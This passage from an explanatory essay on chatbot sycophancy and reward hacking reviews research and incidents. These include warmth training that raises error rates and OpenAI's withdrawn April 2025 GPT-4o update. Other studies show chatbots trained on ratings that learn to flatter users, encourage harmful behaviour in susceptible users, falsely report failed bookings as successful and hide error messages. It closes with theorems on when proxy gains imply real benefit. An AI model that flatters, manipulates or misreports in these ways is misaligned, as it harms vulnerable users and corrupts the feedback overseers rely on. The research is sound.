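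Much of this preference is harmless, because raters often favoured validation when the user was right. But under Shapira and colleagues' theorems, the danger depends on which replies raters choose when the user is wrong. For invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the margin in favour of validation was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where raters slightly preferred the less validating reply. Training on these datasets could therefore push a chatbot in different directions, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined only the labels and trained no models.

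In one experiment, researchers trained models to satisfy an AI judge. They searched for 20 desirable-sounding values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make a judge favour sycophantic replies, and had a language model write grading instructions for each. The instructions for social harmony rewarded replies that avoid contentious corrections even when the user has the facts wrong. After 1,000 training steps, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately in 39.9 percent of test cases, compared with 36.9 percent when the instructions rewarded the opposite of each value. Randomly chosen values sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it. Well-meant grading rules can evidently produce sycophancy, but this experiment doesn't show how often they do, because the researchers selected the values most likely to cause it.

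The largest effect came from information about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of a fictional user, followed by a message written to tempt the model into agreeing with that user. With the profile, inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, and a long technical conversation slightly reduced agreement. The user's profile had a weaker effect when a long conversation separated it from the message.

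When a developer adds memory along with a new model, the chatbot replies in situations that a log collected without memory doesn't cover. If memory was already active when the company collected the log, the certificate is valid, and any approval from the extra agreement counts in the new chatbot's favour.

### Training for warmth

A chatbot can also become more sycophantic without any training on ratings. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took replies from real conversations and had a language model rewrite them in a warmer style with the same content. They then trained five models, ranging from a small Llama to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies. People who compared the models' replies before and after this training found the new ones warmer.

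Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average over four sets of questions on medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the warm models had an error rate 11 points higher than the originals. When the user also expressed an emotion, the gap was 12.1 points. Overall, the warm models were about 40 percent more likely to affirm a false belief.

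Three of the models also went through the same training with replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. Their error rates stayed about the same or fell, by as much as 13 points in some conditions. This suggests that the warm style caused the errors, rather than retraining alone, although Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the two styles may differ in more than warmth. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

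Instructions to be warm can have a similar effect without retraining. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's earlier version of the study, reports that such instructions raised two models' error rates by up to 12 and 14 points when the user held a false belief. The effect was smaller and less consistent than with retraining.

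A developer who checked only approval, benchmark scores and refusals could have missed most of this. On benchmarks of broad knowledge and school mathematics, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on one benchmark. They also refused harmful requests about as often.

The worked example assumed that the new chatbot was friendlier with everyone and agreed more often with people who were wrong. These results make it plausible that one change to a model's style could have both effects. But Ibrahim and colleagues did not measure whether users approved of the warm models, and most of the models they tested are now old.

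### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawn update to ChatGPT shows the same pattern in a product that 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI had trained the model, GPT-4o, on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data.

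In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they may have made the model sycophantic. The company believes the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Shapira and colleagues' theorems show how that can happen. Suppose the primary signal favours corrections by 1 point on average and the thumbs signal favours agreement by 2. Once the thumbs signal has more than half the weight of the primary one, even light optimisation increases sycophancy. OpenAI has not published the rewards, so outsiders cannot check whether this happened.

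OpenAI's live test before the release recorded thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Like the offline evaluations, it was an ordinary product test, and OpenAI does not describe any formal lower bound. A separate certificate for each change would not have covered their combination, because combining two changes that each raise approval produces a third policy.

None of the tests that could decide a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The company therefore had good test results, and its expert testers' doubts were the only reason not to launch. It launched anyway and later called this "the wrong call".

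The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the harm. It started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

Afterwards, OpenAI said that behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality would be reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the live tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process and to let volunteers try some models earlier. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Measuring long-term satisfaction, like other hindsight feedback, would still miss people such as the widower.

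### Sycophancy in later release decisions

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it listed less sycophancy among the model's main improvements, but it continued to offer GPT-4o. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reports that the company withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when it still scored highest for sycophancy among OpenAI's models.

OpenAI's 2026 release documents give more attention to related problems than to sycophancy itself. *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on safety tests of the models that became ChatGPT's defaults in August, covers mental health, emotional reliance, self-harm and factual errors. It does not list an evaluation of sycophancy, though OpenAI may have run one without publishing it. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, opens with a seven-point safety summary that covers subjects such as cyberattacks,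 misaligned actions and high-risk conversations, but not sycophancy.

The August release also shows how OpenAI now handles conflicting test results. In difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, 9.9 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies broke the company's rules, compared with 3.3 percent of the previous model's. A live test had not shown an increase in undesirable replies, and OpenAI released the model and promised to investigate the discrepancy.

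As in the decision of April 2025, favourable live results outweighed a warning, but the live evidence was better this time because it counted bad replies instead of measuring users' approval. OpenAI had explained in its report on GPT-5.1 that live measurements show how common a problem is, while its offline tests use conversations close to the worst case, so both results can be right. A small live test may still miss a rare harm, and OpenAI did not publish the test's size or an upper bound on the rate of bad replies.

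Other companies address sycophancy in evaluation or training. Anthropic compared successive Claude models on relationship guidance, which shows whether a new version is less sycophantic but not what rate of sycophancy would stop a release. Meta decided not to train its social chatbots directly on thumbs-ups, which removes one source of pressure toward sycophancy, but it still judges its releases by engagement.

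### When agreement is the right answer

Users are often right, so training a chatbot to resist them may also make it reject valid corrections. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can learn to stand firm against bare insistence and still accept good evidence. When the model answered correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. When the model answered incorrectly, it received a reference note that supported the right answer.

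Before training, three of the four small open models gave up between 50 and 74 percent of their correct answers under pressure. The fourth, Qwen3, gave up 17 percent. Ma and colleagues then trained the models to keep their correct answers. On one fact-checking dataset, a Llama model gave in 33 percentage points less often, but it also corrected its own mistakes 49 to 54 points less often when given evidence. Before training, the model had answered about 63 percent of the questions correctly. If users challenged every right answer without evidence and every wrong one with good evidence, the training would save about 21 right answers per 100 questions and lose 18 to 20 corrections.

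The conflict did not appear on questions about little-known people and things, where the same training made the same model both firmer and better at using evidence. Training for both goals at once helped, but each model still failed to improve on both in at least one of the four datasets. Ma and colleagues also found that both behaviours rely on many of the same internal components. Their models were small, so larger ones may separate the two more easily.

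*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) similarly suggests that some factual sycophancy may come from a general tendency to believe what is in the conversation, with too much weight on the user's view. When the user and an outside source supported different wrong answers, models followed the outside source more often, in many cases by a wide margin. A model seeking only the user's approval should have followed the user. Removing user ratings from training would not fix the sycophancy that comes from this general tendency.

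Measures of sycophancy have weaknesses too. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviews five common approaches, which include giving the model a description of the user, asking whether it is sure and having another model grade its replies. None of the reviewed studies measured whether people perceived the behaviour as sycophantic. A model that changes its answer when someone asks "Are you sure?" may be unsure rather than sycophantic. Batzner and colleagues recommend a more neutral term, such as "agreeableness bias", for results that don't include human perceptions.

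The criticism has weakened somewhat since then. Cheng and colleagues ran experiments to measure how sycophantic advice affected people, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked their automated grader against human labels and found that the two agreed about 92 percent of the time. But those labels came from researchers and experts, not from the users whose beliefs were at stake. Users' perceptions would not settle the matter either, because many of Cheng and colleagues' participants described a sycophantic chatbot as objective.

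A more practical remedy is to score agreement, correctness and calibration (whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy) separately, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how AI evaluations fail, recommends. If a developer scored only agreement and treated less of it as better, a chatbot that contradicted every user would get the best score, even when the users were right.

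## How manipulation changes the person who gives the score

A sycophantic reply can earn a thumbs-up without changing the user's mind. The user in the worked example already believed, wrongly, that antibiotics cure colds and liked hearing it confirmed. In other conversations, the chatbot changes the user's beliefs before they rate the reply. It may convince a user who is unsure whether to skip a dose of medicine that skipping it is sensible, and the user will then rate the advice highly because of that new belief.

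### Misjudgement and influence

A user misjudges a conversation when their views stay fixed but they score it wrongly, perhaps because they lack a fact. A conversation influences a user when it changes their beliefs, mood or standards before they give a score. To tell the two apart, we can imagine that the user has a twin who did not have the conversation but scores its transcript. If the twin makes the same mistake, the user has misjudged the conversation. If the twin is dismayed by a conversation that the user praised, the conversation has probably influenced the user.

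Rational persuasion and manipulation can both change the person who gives the score. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) distinguishes rational persuasion, which gives people facts and reasons they can examine, from manipulation, which gets around their ability to reason by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Influence can be good, as when a tutor teaches a pupil to spot weak arguments and so changes how the pupil will rate the next lesson.

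A judge who grades replies one at a time can miss influence, because an early reply may pay off only through its effect on later ratings. Let $R(\tau,\theta)$ be the score that a user in state of mind $\theta$ gives to session $\tau$. If the old chatbot produces session $\tau$ and leaves the user in state $\theta$, and the new one produces $\tau'$ and leaves them in $\theta'$, the change in the final score is

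$$R(\tau',\theta')-R(\tau,\theta)=\big[R(\tau',\theta)-R(\tau,\theta)\big]+\big[R(\tau',\theta')-R(\tau',\theta)\big].$$

The first bracket is the change in the session, judged by the same standards, and the second is the change in the standards. Suppose average approval rises from 0.60 to 0.70. If unchanged users would also have given the new sessions 0.70, the whole gain is an improvement. If they would have given them 0.55, the sessions got worse by 0.05 and the change in the users added 0.15. The log contains only the final ratings, so we can't tell from it which happened.

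The certificate is valid whether or not the chatbot manipulates the user, because every term that describes the user cancels in the importance weights, including how replies change the user's mind.

### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gave the first controlled demonstration that training a chatbot on user feedback can teach it to manipulate the users who are easiest to exploit. Language models played the users in four settings.

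| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | The user is tempted by something harmful, such as gambling or drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking-assistance | The booking tool fails, but the user can't see the error | To claim success or discourage the booking |
| Action-advice | The user is unsure about trying something harmful | To play down the risks |
| Political-questions | The question reveals the user's politics | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

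The main experiments started with a small, safety-trained Llama 3 model. In each round, the researchers collected conversations with the latest version of the chatbot and had the simulated user rate its replies from 1 to 10. They treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, then trained the chatbot on both groups. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. When a pharmacist with a lottery addiction considered selling medication from work to pay for tickets, the trained chatbot called the plan clever and gave advice on avoiding notice.

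Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy-talk users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval, while the others preferred appropriate advice. The chatbot had access to a stored profile of each user, including character traits. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and treated the other 98 percent normally. For example, the researchers gave it the same message from a restaurant owner who had shouted at his staff and his wife, paired with two different profiles. The chatbot suggested exploring the causes of his anger when the profile described him as open to feedback, but told him to assert his dominance when the profile described him as believing the chatbot was infallible.

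In a blog post about the study, the researchers report that gameable users received almost the same amount of harmful behaviour whatever their share of the population. They argue that the number of these users in the training data matters more than their percentage. If so, a large product is at greater risk than a small one, since 2 percent of a million sessions is 20,000.

The chatbot could also use arbitrary cues. When the groups differed only in favourite colour, it learned to target people who liked red. When the opening messages were identical and it had to work out the user's type during the conversation, it behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent of those with other users.

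These follow-up experiments used equal numbers of gameable and other users, which makes guessing worthwhile. If only 2 percent are gameable and the chatbot can't identify them, a harmful reply raises the average reward only if the gain from a gameable user is more than 49 times the loss from any other user. The result at 2 percent therefore depends on the stored profiles.

Most of these failures are misjudgements. The therapy-talk users wanted encouragement from the start, and the booking users couldn't see the error. Williams and colleagues describe the chatbot as exploiting faults in users' feedback rather than changing what users value. Action-advice comes closest to influence, because the chatbot persuades users to act and they then rate the rest of the conversation. But the researchers made the harmful choice feel good, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. The experiments are good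 evidence that a chatbot can learn through training to find and exploit weak raters, but much weaker evidence that it can learn to change people's standards.

### Safety training and filtering

Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75 percent of the data, they did little to reduce the harm, though they improved the chatbot's results on standard tests. In the version of the paper published in 2025, the original model scored 0.14 on a sycophancy benchmark where higher scores are worse, and the model trained on therapy-talk with only gameable users scored 0.21. Adding safety examples lowered the score to 0.06, but the chatbot still behaved harmfully in therapy-talk. The model trained with 2 percent gameable users scored 0.13, so a developer who relied on this benchmark would have found nothing wrong.

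The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm but did not eliminate it. In therapy-talk, GPT-4o-mini eventually rejected almost every conversation, yet the chatbot still became harmful. The remaining conversations were mild, but the more encouraging ones had higher ratings, and the chatbot apparently extrapolated from that pattern. GPT-4o-mini could still have blocked most of the harmful therapy-talk replies before users saw them.

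In the booking-assistance task, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned to discourage people from booking instead. One user wanted a film festival pass but worried about reading subtitles. After the booking tool failed, the chatbot agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested watching a shorter film first. The judge missed many such replies, even though its instructions explained that users couldn't see the errors. In the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll compares this to a game of whack-a-mole, since removing one form of manipulation leaves the incentive for another.

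A certificate gives some protection against new behaviour, because replies that never occur in the log cannot raise the weighted estimate. The protection weakens when a developer releases several versions and uses the log from each to certify the next. With importance weights capped at 5, a manipulative reply that appears in 0.1 percent of sessions could rise to 0.5, 2.5, 12.5 and then 62.5 percent over four releases without exceeding the cap.

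### Later experiments, including some with real people

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three of the four settings and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were gameable. They measured how much more harmfully each model treated gameable users than the others. In therapy-talk, larger models exploited gameable users less, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation. In action-advice and political-questions, larger models exploited gameable users more, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.72, respectively.

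Further experiments traced the reversal to features of the settings, such as whether the chatbot was acting as a therapist and whether it had to infer the user's weakness from their writing. Most safety benchmarks did not predict which models would become exploitative, although models that did well on a sycophancy test exploited users less in the action-advice setting. The models were small and mostly old, so these trends may not extend to current chatbots.

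There is also evidence from real people, but it covers only parts of the process. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which preference training led models to mislead human annotators into misjudging answers to factual and coding questions.

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind found evidence of influence across nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated their position on a question of policy, finance or health from 0 to 100, discussed the question with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns, and rated their position again. They could also act on their view, including by committing money. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal and, in one condition, also told it to use manipulative techniques. A control group read information cards that favoured one side.

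The model could change people's beliefs and behaviour, but how often it used manipulative techniques did not reliably predict how much people changed. A filter that counts such techniques could therefore miss the conversations that influence people most. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites a related study by Sabour and colleagues, in which chatbots with hidden goals but no instructions on which tactics to use steered people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions.

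In both studies the researchers chose the goal, so neither shows that a chatbot would learn to influence people from being trained on their ratings. The closest test is Meta's training on heart reactions. Han and colleagues say that the unwanted friendliness it produced, such as the repeated goodbyes, puts "a hard limit" on how far they optimise for hearts. They did not report whether the chatbot changed users' beliefs or treated susceptible users differently.

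### A small group inside a good average

If a chatbot harms only a few users, the harm may not show up in the average. In this invented example, 2 percent of users are susceptible and the new chatbot has learned to recognise them.

| Users | Share | Approval, old | Approval, new | Benefit, old | Benefit, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others | 98% | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Susceptible | 2% | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
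| All | 100% | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The susceptible users lose nearly all their benefit, but average benefit still rises because everyone else gains slightly. This chatbot could therefore qualify even for a certificate of average benefit, which developers can rarely compute.

The developer could certify each group separately, but that takes far more data. In a log of 10,000 sessions, 200 would come from the susceptible group. With weights of up to 5, Hoeffding's margin for the new chatbot is 0.068 for the whole log but 0.48 for this group. To bring the group's margin down to 0.068, the developer would need 10,000 sessions from the group, which means about 500,000 in total. To protect 50 groups of this size at the same overall error rate, they would need about a million.

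Developers would also have to know who belongs to the group. A developer who checks age, country and language would miss a chatbot that targets people who like red. If the certificate is for approval, finding the right group makes things worse, because the susceptible users, who are harmed most, would have the largest certified gain. Their approval rises by 0.35, seven times as much as everyone else's.

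### Whose preferences count when they change

Even a developer who could observe exactly how a chatbot changes its users would still have to decide whether to trust a user's earlier or later judgement. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adds a person's changing state of mind $\theta$ to the usual model of reinforcement learning, so the same action can have a different reward $R_\theta$ before and after the person changes.

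Their main example is Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. At first, Bob would rate this content at −100. Once he believes the theories, he rates more of it at +100. If we add up his ratings as he gives them, three rounds score −100, +100 and +100, so the total is +100 despite the initial loss. If Bob instead rates all three rounds at the end, the total is +300. Under this rule, even a single round gets a positive score. A rating at the end of a chatbot session works in the same way, since it comes from a person whom the session may have changed.

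Judging everything by Bob's original views would protect him here, but it can also prevent good changes. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot whose user at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A system that serves the user's original preferences would encourage these patterns, even if he would later have questioned them.

They compare eight rules for deciding which preferences count, and find that each can either reward unwanted influence or make the system too cautious to be useful. The most cautious allows a policy $\pi$ only if every version of the person would prefer it to the system doing nothing, $\pi_0$:

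$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta\Big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta\Big]\quad\text{for every }\theta.$$

In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes. These deliberately simple examples show that the difficulty remains even when every preference is known. The influence can also seem welcome if the story changes but the numbers stay the same, so we cannot identify the right rule from the mathematics alone.

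A developer could adapt the cautious rule by using the old chatbot as the baseline instead of doing nothing. They would then need to certify that the new chatbot is better than the old one by the standards users had before the conversation as well as by those they had afterwards. Ordinary logs contain only ratings given afterwards. To estimate the earlier standards, the developer could ask similar people who had not taken part to rate the transcripts, but these people would be judging someone else's problem.

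Measuring over a longer period doesn't solve the problem either. For a simple class of problems, Carroll and colleagues prove that if influencing a person eventually raises their average ratings above any level achievable without influence, then the policy that maximises ratings over a long enough period will influence them. Using a bound on a month of approval could therefore favour influence that raises ratings too slowly to help within one session. But a short period misses later harms, such as the distrust that follows clickbait.

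### When raters see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study misjudgement without any change in the rater's values. The rater sees only part of what the system did and has to guess the rest. In one example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages. If the user takes a log without errors as a good sign, the assistant learns in training to hide the error messages.

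Lang and colleagues write $J$ for the true average value of a policy and $J_{\text{obs}}$ for the value it appears to have to the rater. The average overestimate is $\bar E^{+}$ and the average underestimate is $\bar E^{-}$. It follows from these definitions that when a developer changes the policy,

$$\Delta J=\Delta J_{\text{obs}}-\Delta\bar E^{+}+\Delta\bar E^{-}.$$

A certificate for ratings bounds only $\Delta J_{\text{obs}}$. Suppose 20 percent of bookings fail, and users approve of 80 percent of sessions when they believe the booking succeeded and 20 percent when they learn that it failed. An honest chatbot then has an average rating of 0.68, and one that always claims success has an average of 0.80. The whole gain of 0.12 is overestimation. The true value does not rise, and it probably falls, because people who don't know their booking failed can't make another.

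The main theorem concerns a policy that is optimal for $J_{\text{obs}}$ but not for $J$, when what the rater sees depends only on what happened and not on chance. Compared with a truly optimal policy that does not also maximise $J_{\text{obs}}$, such a policy must lead the rater to overestimate it more, give up true value to avoid being underestimated, or do both. Lang and colleagues call the first deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. An assistant overjustifies if it fills the screen with details that the user doesn't want, only to prove that it did the work.

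A developer may be able to correct for the rater's limited view. In four small tests with a synthetic rater, a method given exact information about what the rater would believe found the best policy three times, while ordinary training never did. But another theorem shows that some uncertainty can remain even with unlimited ratings. If a clean installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, the developer cannot learn from the ratings how much the user would mind the suppression. More ratings would tighten the certificate but would not remove this uncertainty.

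The two theories suggest different remedies. Showing users the failed booking would correct their misjudgement, but showing Bob the whole transcript might not change his rating, because he now likes what it contains.

### Whether simulated users exaggerate the danger

Williams and colleagues found that training produced bad advice, but a sceptic can object that they had told the language model playing the user to reward it. Real users might be warier. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks and found that the simulators gave uniformly more positive feedback. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites several studies in which simulated users were too predictable and cooperative.

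The errors go in both directions. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), tests with simulated users underestimated AI agents' success with American users on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones.

Williams and colleagues reply that only a small minority of real users need to behave like the simulated ones. This is plausible, especially as real Claude users gave more thumbs-ups than average to conversations with the potential to distort their judgement. That would make the effect possible, but it doesn't show how large the effect is. The simulated users also rated every conversation, while only about one Meta AI message in a thousand gets a heart. If 2 percent of users were susceptible and gave hearts at the usual rate, a million messages would get about 20 hearts from them. A large company would still collect enough of these hearts to learn from, but a small one might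 not.

A randomised trial with real users could settle much of this. Participants would get either a chatbot trained further on real reactions or the version from before that training. The researchers would measure participants' susceptibility beforehand and their beliefs before and after, follow up on what they did, and have people outside the trial rate the transcripts. If half of the susceptible users normally had a good outcome, the trial would need about 390 of them per version to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a fall of 10 percentage points. Because susceptible users make up 2 percent of the population, the researchers would have to recruit nearly 20,000 people per version or screen for susceptible users first. Deliberately exposing susceptible users to a chatbot that might harm them would be hard to justify, which is one reason Williams and colleagues used simulations.

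Meta could run a safer check, in which no vulnerable person has to talk to a chatbot, using the three chatbots it has already trained with different weights on hearts. Researchers could send each chatbot the same messages with profiles of susceptible and independent users, and have people grade the replies. If the gap in grades between the two profiles grew with the weight on hearts, this would be the first direct sign that training on real reactions produces the targeting seen in the simulations.

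## When a proven gain on the proxy implies a gain in benefit

A developer who has certified a gain in approval still has to rule out that the new chatbot achieved it by flattering users, exploiting susceptible ones or hiding its failures. No list of such checks can be complete. A transfer theorem instead derives a gain in benefit from a gain in the proxy and a condition on how the two relate. Several of these theorems exist, but chatbots will rarely meet their conditions.

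### The change in the gap

Let $b$ be the benefit of a session and $R$ its proxy score, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A policy's average benefit equals its average proxy score plus the average gap, $G(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[b-R]$. Subtracting the old chatbot's averages from the new one's gives

$$\Delta B=\Delta V+\Delta G.$$

This identity is exact. A certificate bounds $\Delta V$ and leaves $\Delta G$ open.

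In the example of the sycophantic chatbot, approval rose from 0.60 to 0.70 while benefit fell from 0.50 to 0.44. The average gap (benefit minus approval) fell from −0.10 to −0.26, a drop of 0.16 that outweighed the 0.10 gain in approval. Most of the drop came from users with a mistaken belief. Their gap averages −0.80 when a reply agrees with them and +0.20 when it corrects them. The new chatbot agrees with them 90 percent of the time instead of 30 percent, which lowers their average gap by 0.60 and the overall average by 0.12. The other 0.04 came from the remaining users, who approved of the friendlier replies more often without benefiting more.

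The size of the gap doesn't matter by itself. If every session's score were 0.3 too high, $G$ would be the same for both chatbots and the whole gain would transfer. Transfer fails when the new chatbot produces more of the kinds of session that the proxy overrates most. Manipulation also makes transfer fail, because a session that lowers the user's standards ends with a score that is too high.

### Close agreement in every session

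The simplest condition is that the proxy never differs from benefit by more than some amount $\varepsilon$, in any session. Each chatbot's average gap then lies between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, so the gap can change by at most $2\varepsilon$:

$$\Delta B\ge\Delta V-2\varepsilon.$$

For the certified gain of 0.018 in the worked example to imply a gain in benefit, the error would have to stay below 0.009 in every session either chatbot might produce.

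*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) gives a version for scores that add up over the steps of a conversation. With $H$ steps and an error of at most $\varepsilon$ per step, the loss is at most $2H\varepsilon$. If a session had 20 scored turns, a gain of 0.018 would exceed this maximum loss only if the error were below 0.00045 per turn. The paper's steps are tokens, which outnumber turns, so the error per step would have to be even smaller.

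Real proxies are far less accurate than this. Since a constant error cancels, the condition requires the gap to vary by less than 0.018 between any two kinds of session. In the sycophancy example it varies by 1.0, more than 50 times as much. In Amazon's study of shop and airline requests, more than half of the conversations that raters found satisfactory had failed. A developer also couldn't verify the condition by testing a sample, because that would measure the typical error but not the largest possible one.

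The bound can be tightened when the two chatbots behave alike, because the factor of 2 allows for policies that have no sessions in common. If they would produce the same session 90 percent of the time, only the other 10 percent can change the average gap. The loss is then at most $0.2\varepsilon$, and the permitted error rises from 0.009 to 0.09. Most of the stronger results use this tradeoff, in which a smaller change in behaviour allows a less accurate proxy.

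### Which proxies can be hacked

Even if the proxy ranks replies correctly, a gain in its average doesn't guarantee a gain in average benefit. Suppose a chatbot's bad, middling and excellent replies have benefits of 0, 0.5 and 1 and approval rates of 0, 0.6 and 1, so approval ranks them correctly. An old chatbot that gives 45 percent bad and 55 percent excellent replies averages 0.55 on both measures. A new one that always gives the middling reply averages 0.60 on approval and 0.50 on benefit, so approval rises by 0.05 while benefit falls by the same amount.

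In 2022, Skalse and colleagues proposed calling a proxy "unhackable" if raising it can never lower the true objective. According to the summary of their result in *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), this holds only when the proxy is the true objective on a different scale. By that standard practically every proxy is hackable, so the label can't help a developer choose between proxies.

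Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan therefore define reward hacking relative to a base policy, which here is the logging policy. A score counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward across the base policy's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy earns a lower true reward than the base policy does. Requiring a correlation excludes scores that were never sensible, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. Because the comparison is with the base policy, a chatbot that gains 0.10 in approval and only 0.001 in benefit isn't reward hacking, even if a better version could have gained far more benefit.

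### A bound from the correlation

Their main theorem bounds the gain in benefit for any new policy that does nothing the base policy would never do:

$$\frac{\Delta B}{\sigma_B}\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(\frac{\Delta V}{\sigma_V}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Here $\Delta B$ and $\Delta V$ are the gains in average benefit and average proxy score. Across the base policy's sessions, benefit and proxy score have standard deviations $\sigma_B$ and $\sigma_V$ and correlation $r$. The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy differs from the base policy. It equals the variance of the importance weight across the logged sessions, and is zero when the two policies are identical. Laidlaw and colleagues state the theorem for individual steps, and treating a whole session as one step gives the form above.

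The proof splits the standardised proxy score into $r$ times the standardised benefit plus a remainder. Across the base policy's sessions, the remainder is uncorrelated with benefit and has variance $1-r^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy change of size $\chi^2$ can raise the remainder's average by at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. Any proxy gain beyond that amount must come from a gain in benefit.

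Suppose the proxy gain is 0.2 standard deviations, about the size of a rise in approval from 0.60 to 0.70, and $\chi^2$ is 0.1. If the correlation between proxy and benefit is 0.5, the lower bound on the change in benefit is −0.11 standard deviations, so users may be worse off. If the correlation is 0.9, the bound is +0.07, so they must be better off. The bound crosses zero at a correlation of about 0.775.

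The general condition for a guaranteed gain is

$$r^2+\frac{(\Delta V/\sigma_V)^2}{\chi^2}>1.$$

The second term is the squared correlation between a session's importance weight and its proxy score across the logged sessions. The earlier rule for chains of proxies applies here, with one link from the change in policy to the proxy and another from the proxy to benefit. A developer can strengthen the chain by finding a better proxy or by avoiding policy changes that don't raise the score.

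*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) derives the exact worst case over all true rewards with a given correlation. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, the worst case is a gain of 0.073 standard deviations instead of 0.069. The break-even correlation stays at 0.775, so a developer can get below it only with more information about benefit, not with a better proof.

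### Applying the bound to a chatbot

Long conversations sharply raise the required correlation between the proxy and benefit. If each of 20 turns independently contributes a divergence of 0.1, the session's divergence is $1.1^{20}-1\approx5.7$. The same proxy gain of 0.2 standard deviations then implies a gain in benefit only if the correlation exceeds 0.997. To keep the session's divergence at 0.1, the developer would have to limit each turn's divergence to about 0.005.

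The certificate's margin raises the required correlation. In the worked example, the estimated gain was 0.10 but the certified gain was only 0.018, or 0.037 standard deviations of approval. With a divergence of 0.1, the certified gain implies a gain in benefit only if the correlation exceeds 0.993. Logging more sessions doesn't help with most proxy problems, but it would help here by bringing the certified gain closer to the estimate. At best, this could lower the required correlation to roughly 0.77.

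The theorem requires the correlation between proxy and benefit across individual sessions of the old chatbot. Many correlations that developers report are of a different kind. The 0.95 correlation for Meta's model of heart reactions, for example, is across chatbot versions and doesn't involve benefit. The Amazon study measured something close to what the theorem requires, but the correlation between people's ratings and success was −0.15, and the theorem doesn't apply when the correlation is negative.

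Even a fairly high correlation between approval and benefit can hide the problem. In the sycophancy example, the logged approval and benefit rates are compatible with a correlation as high as 0.70, because the two can agree in most ordinary sessions. But among users with a mistaken belief, the replies that earn more approval bring less benefit, and the new chatbot changes these replies most. That change alone produces a divergence of about 0.34, so the theorem would require a correlation of at least 0.94 and rightly gives no guarantee here.

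### Experiments with a penalty on distance

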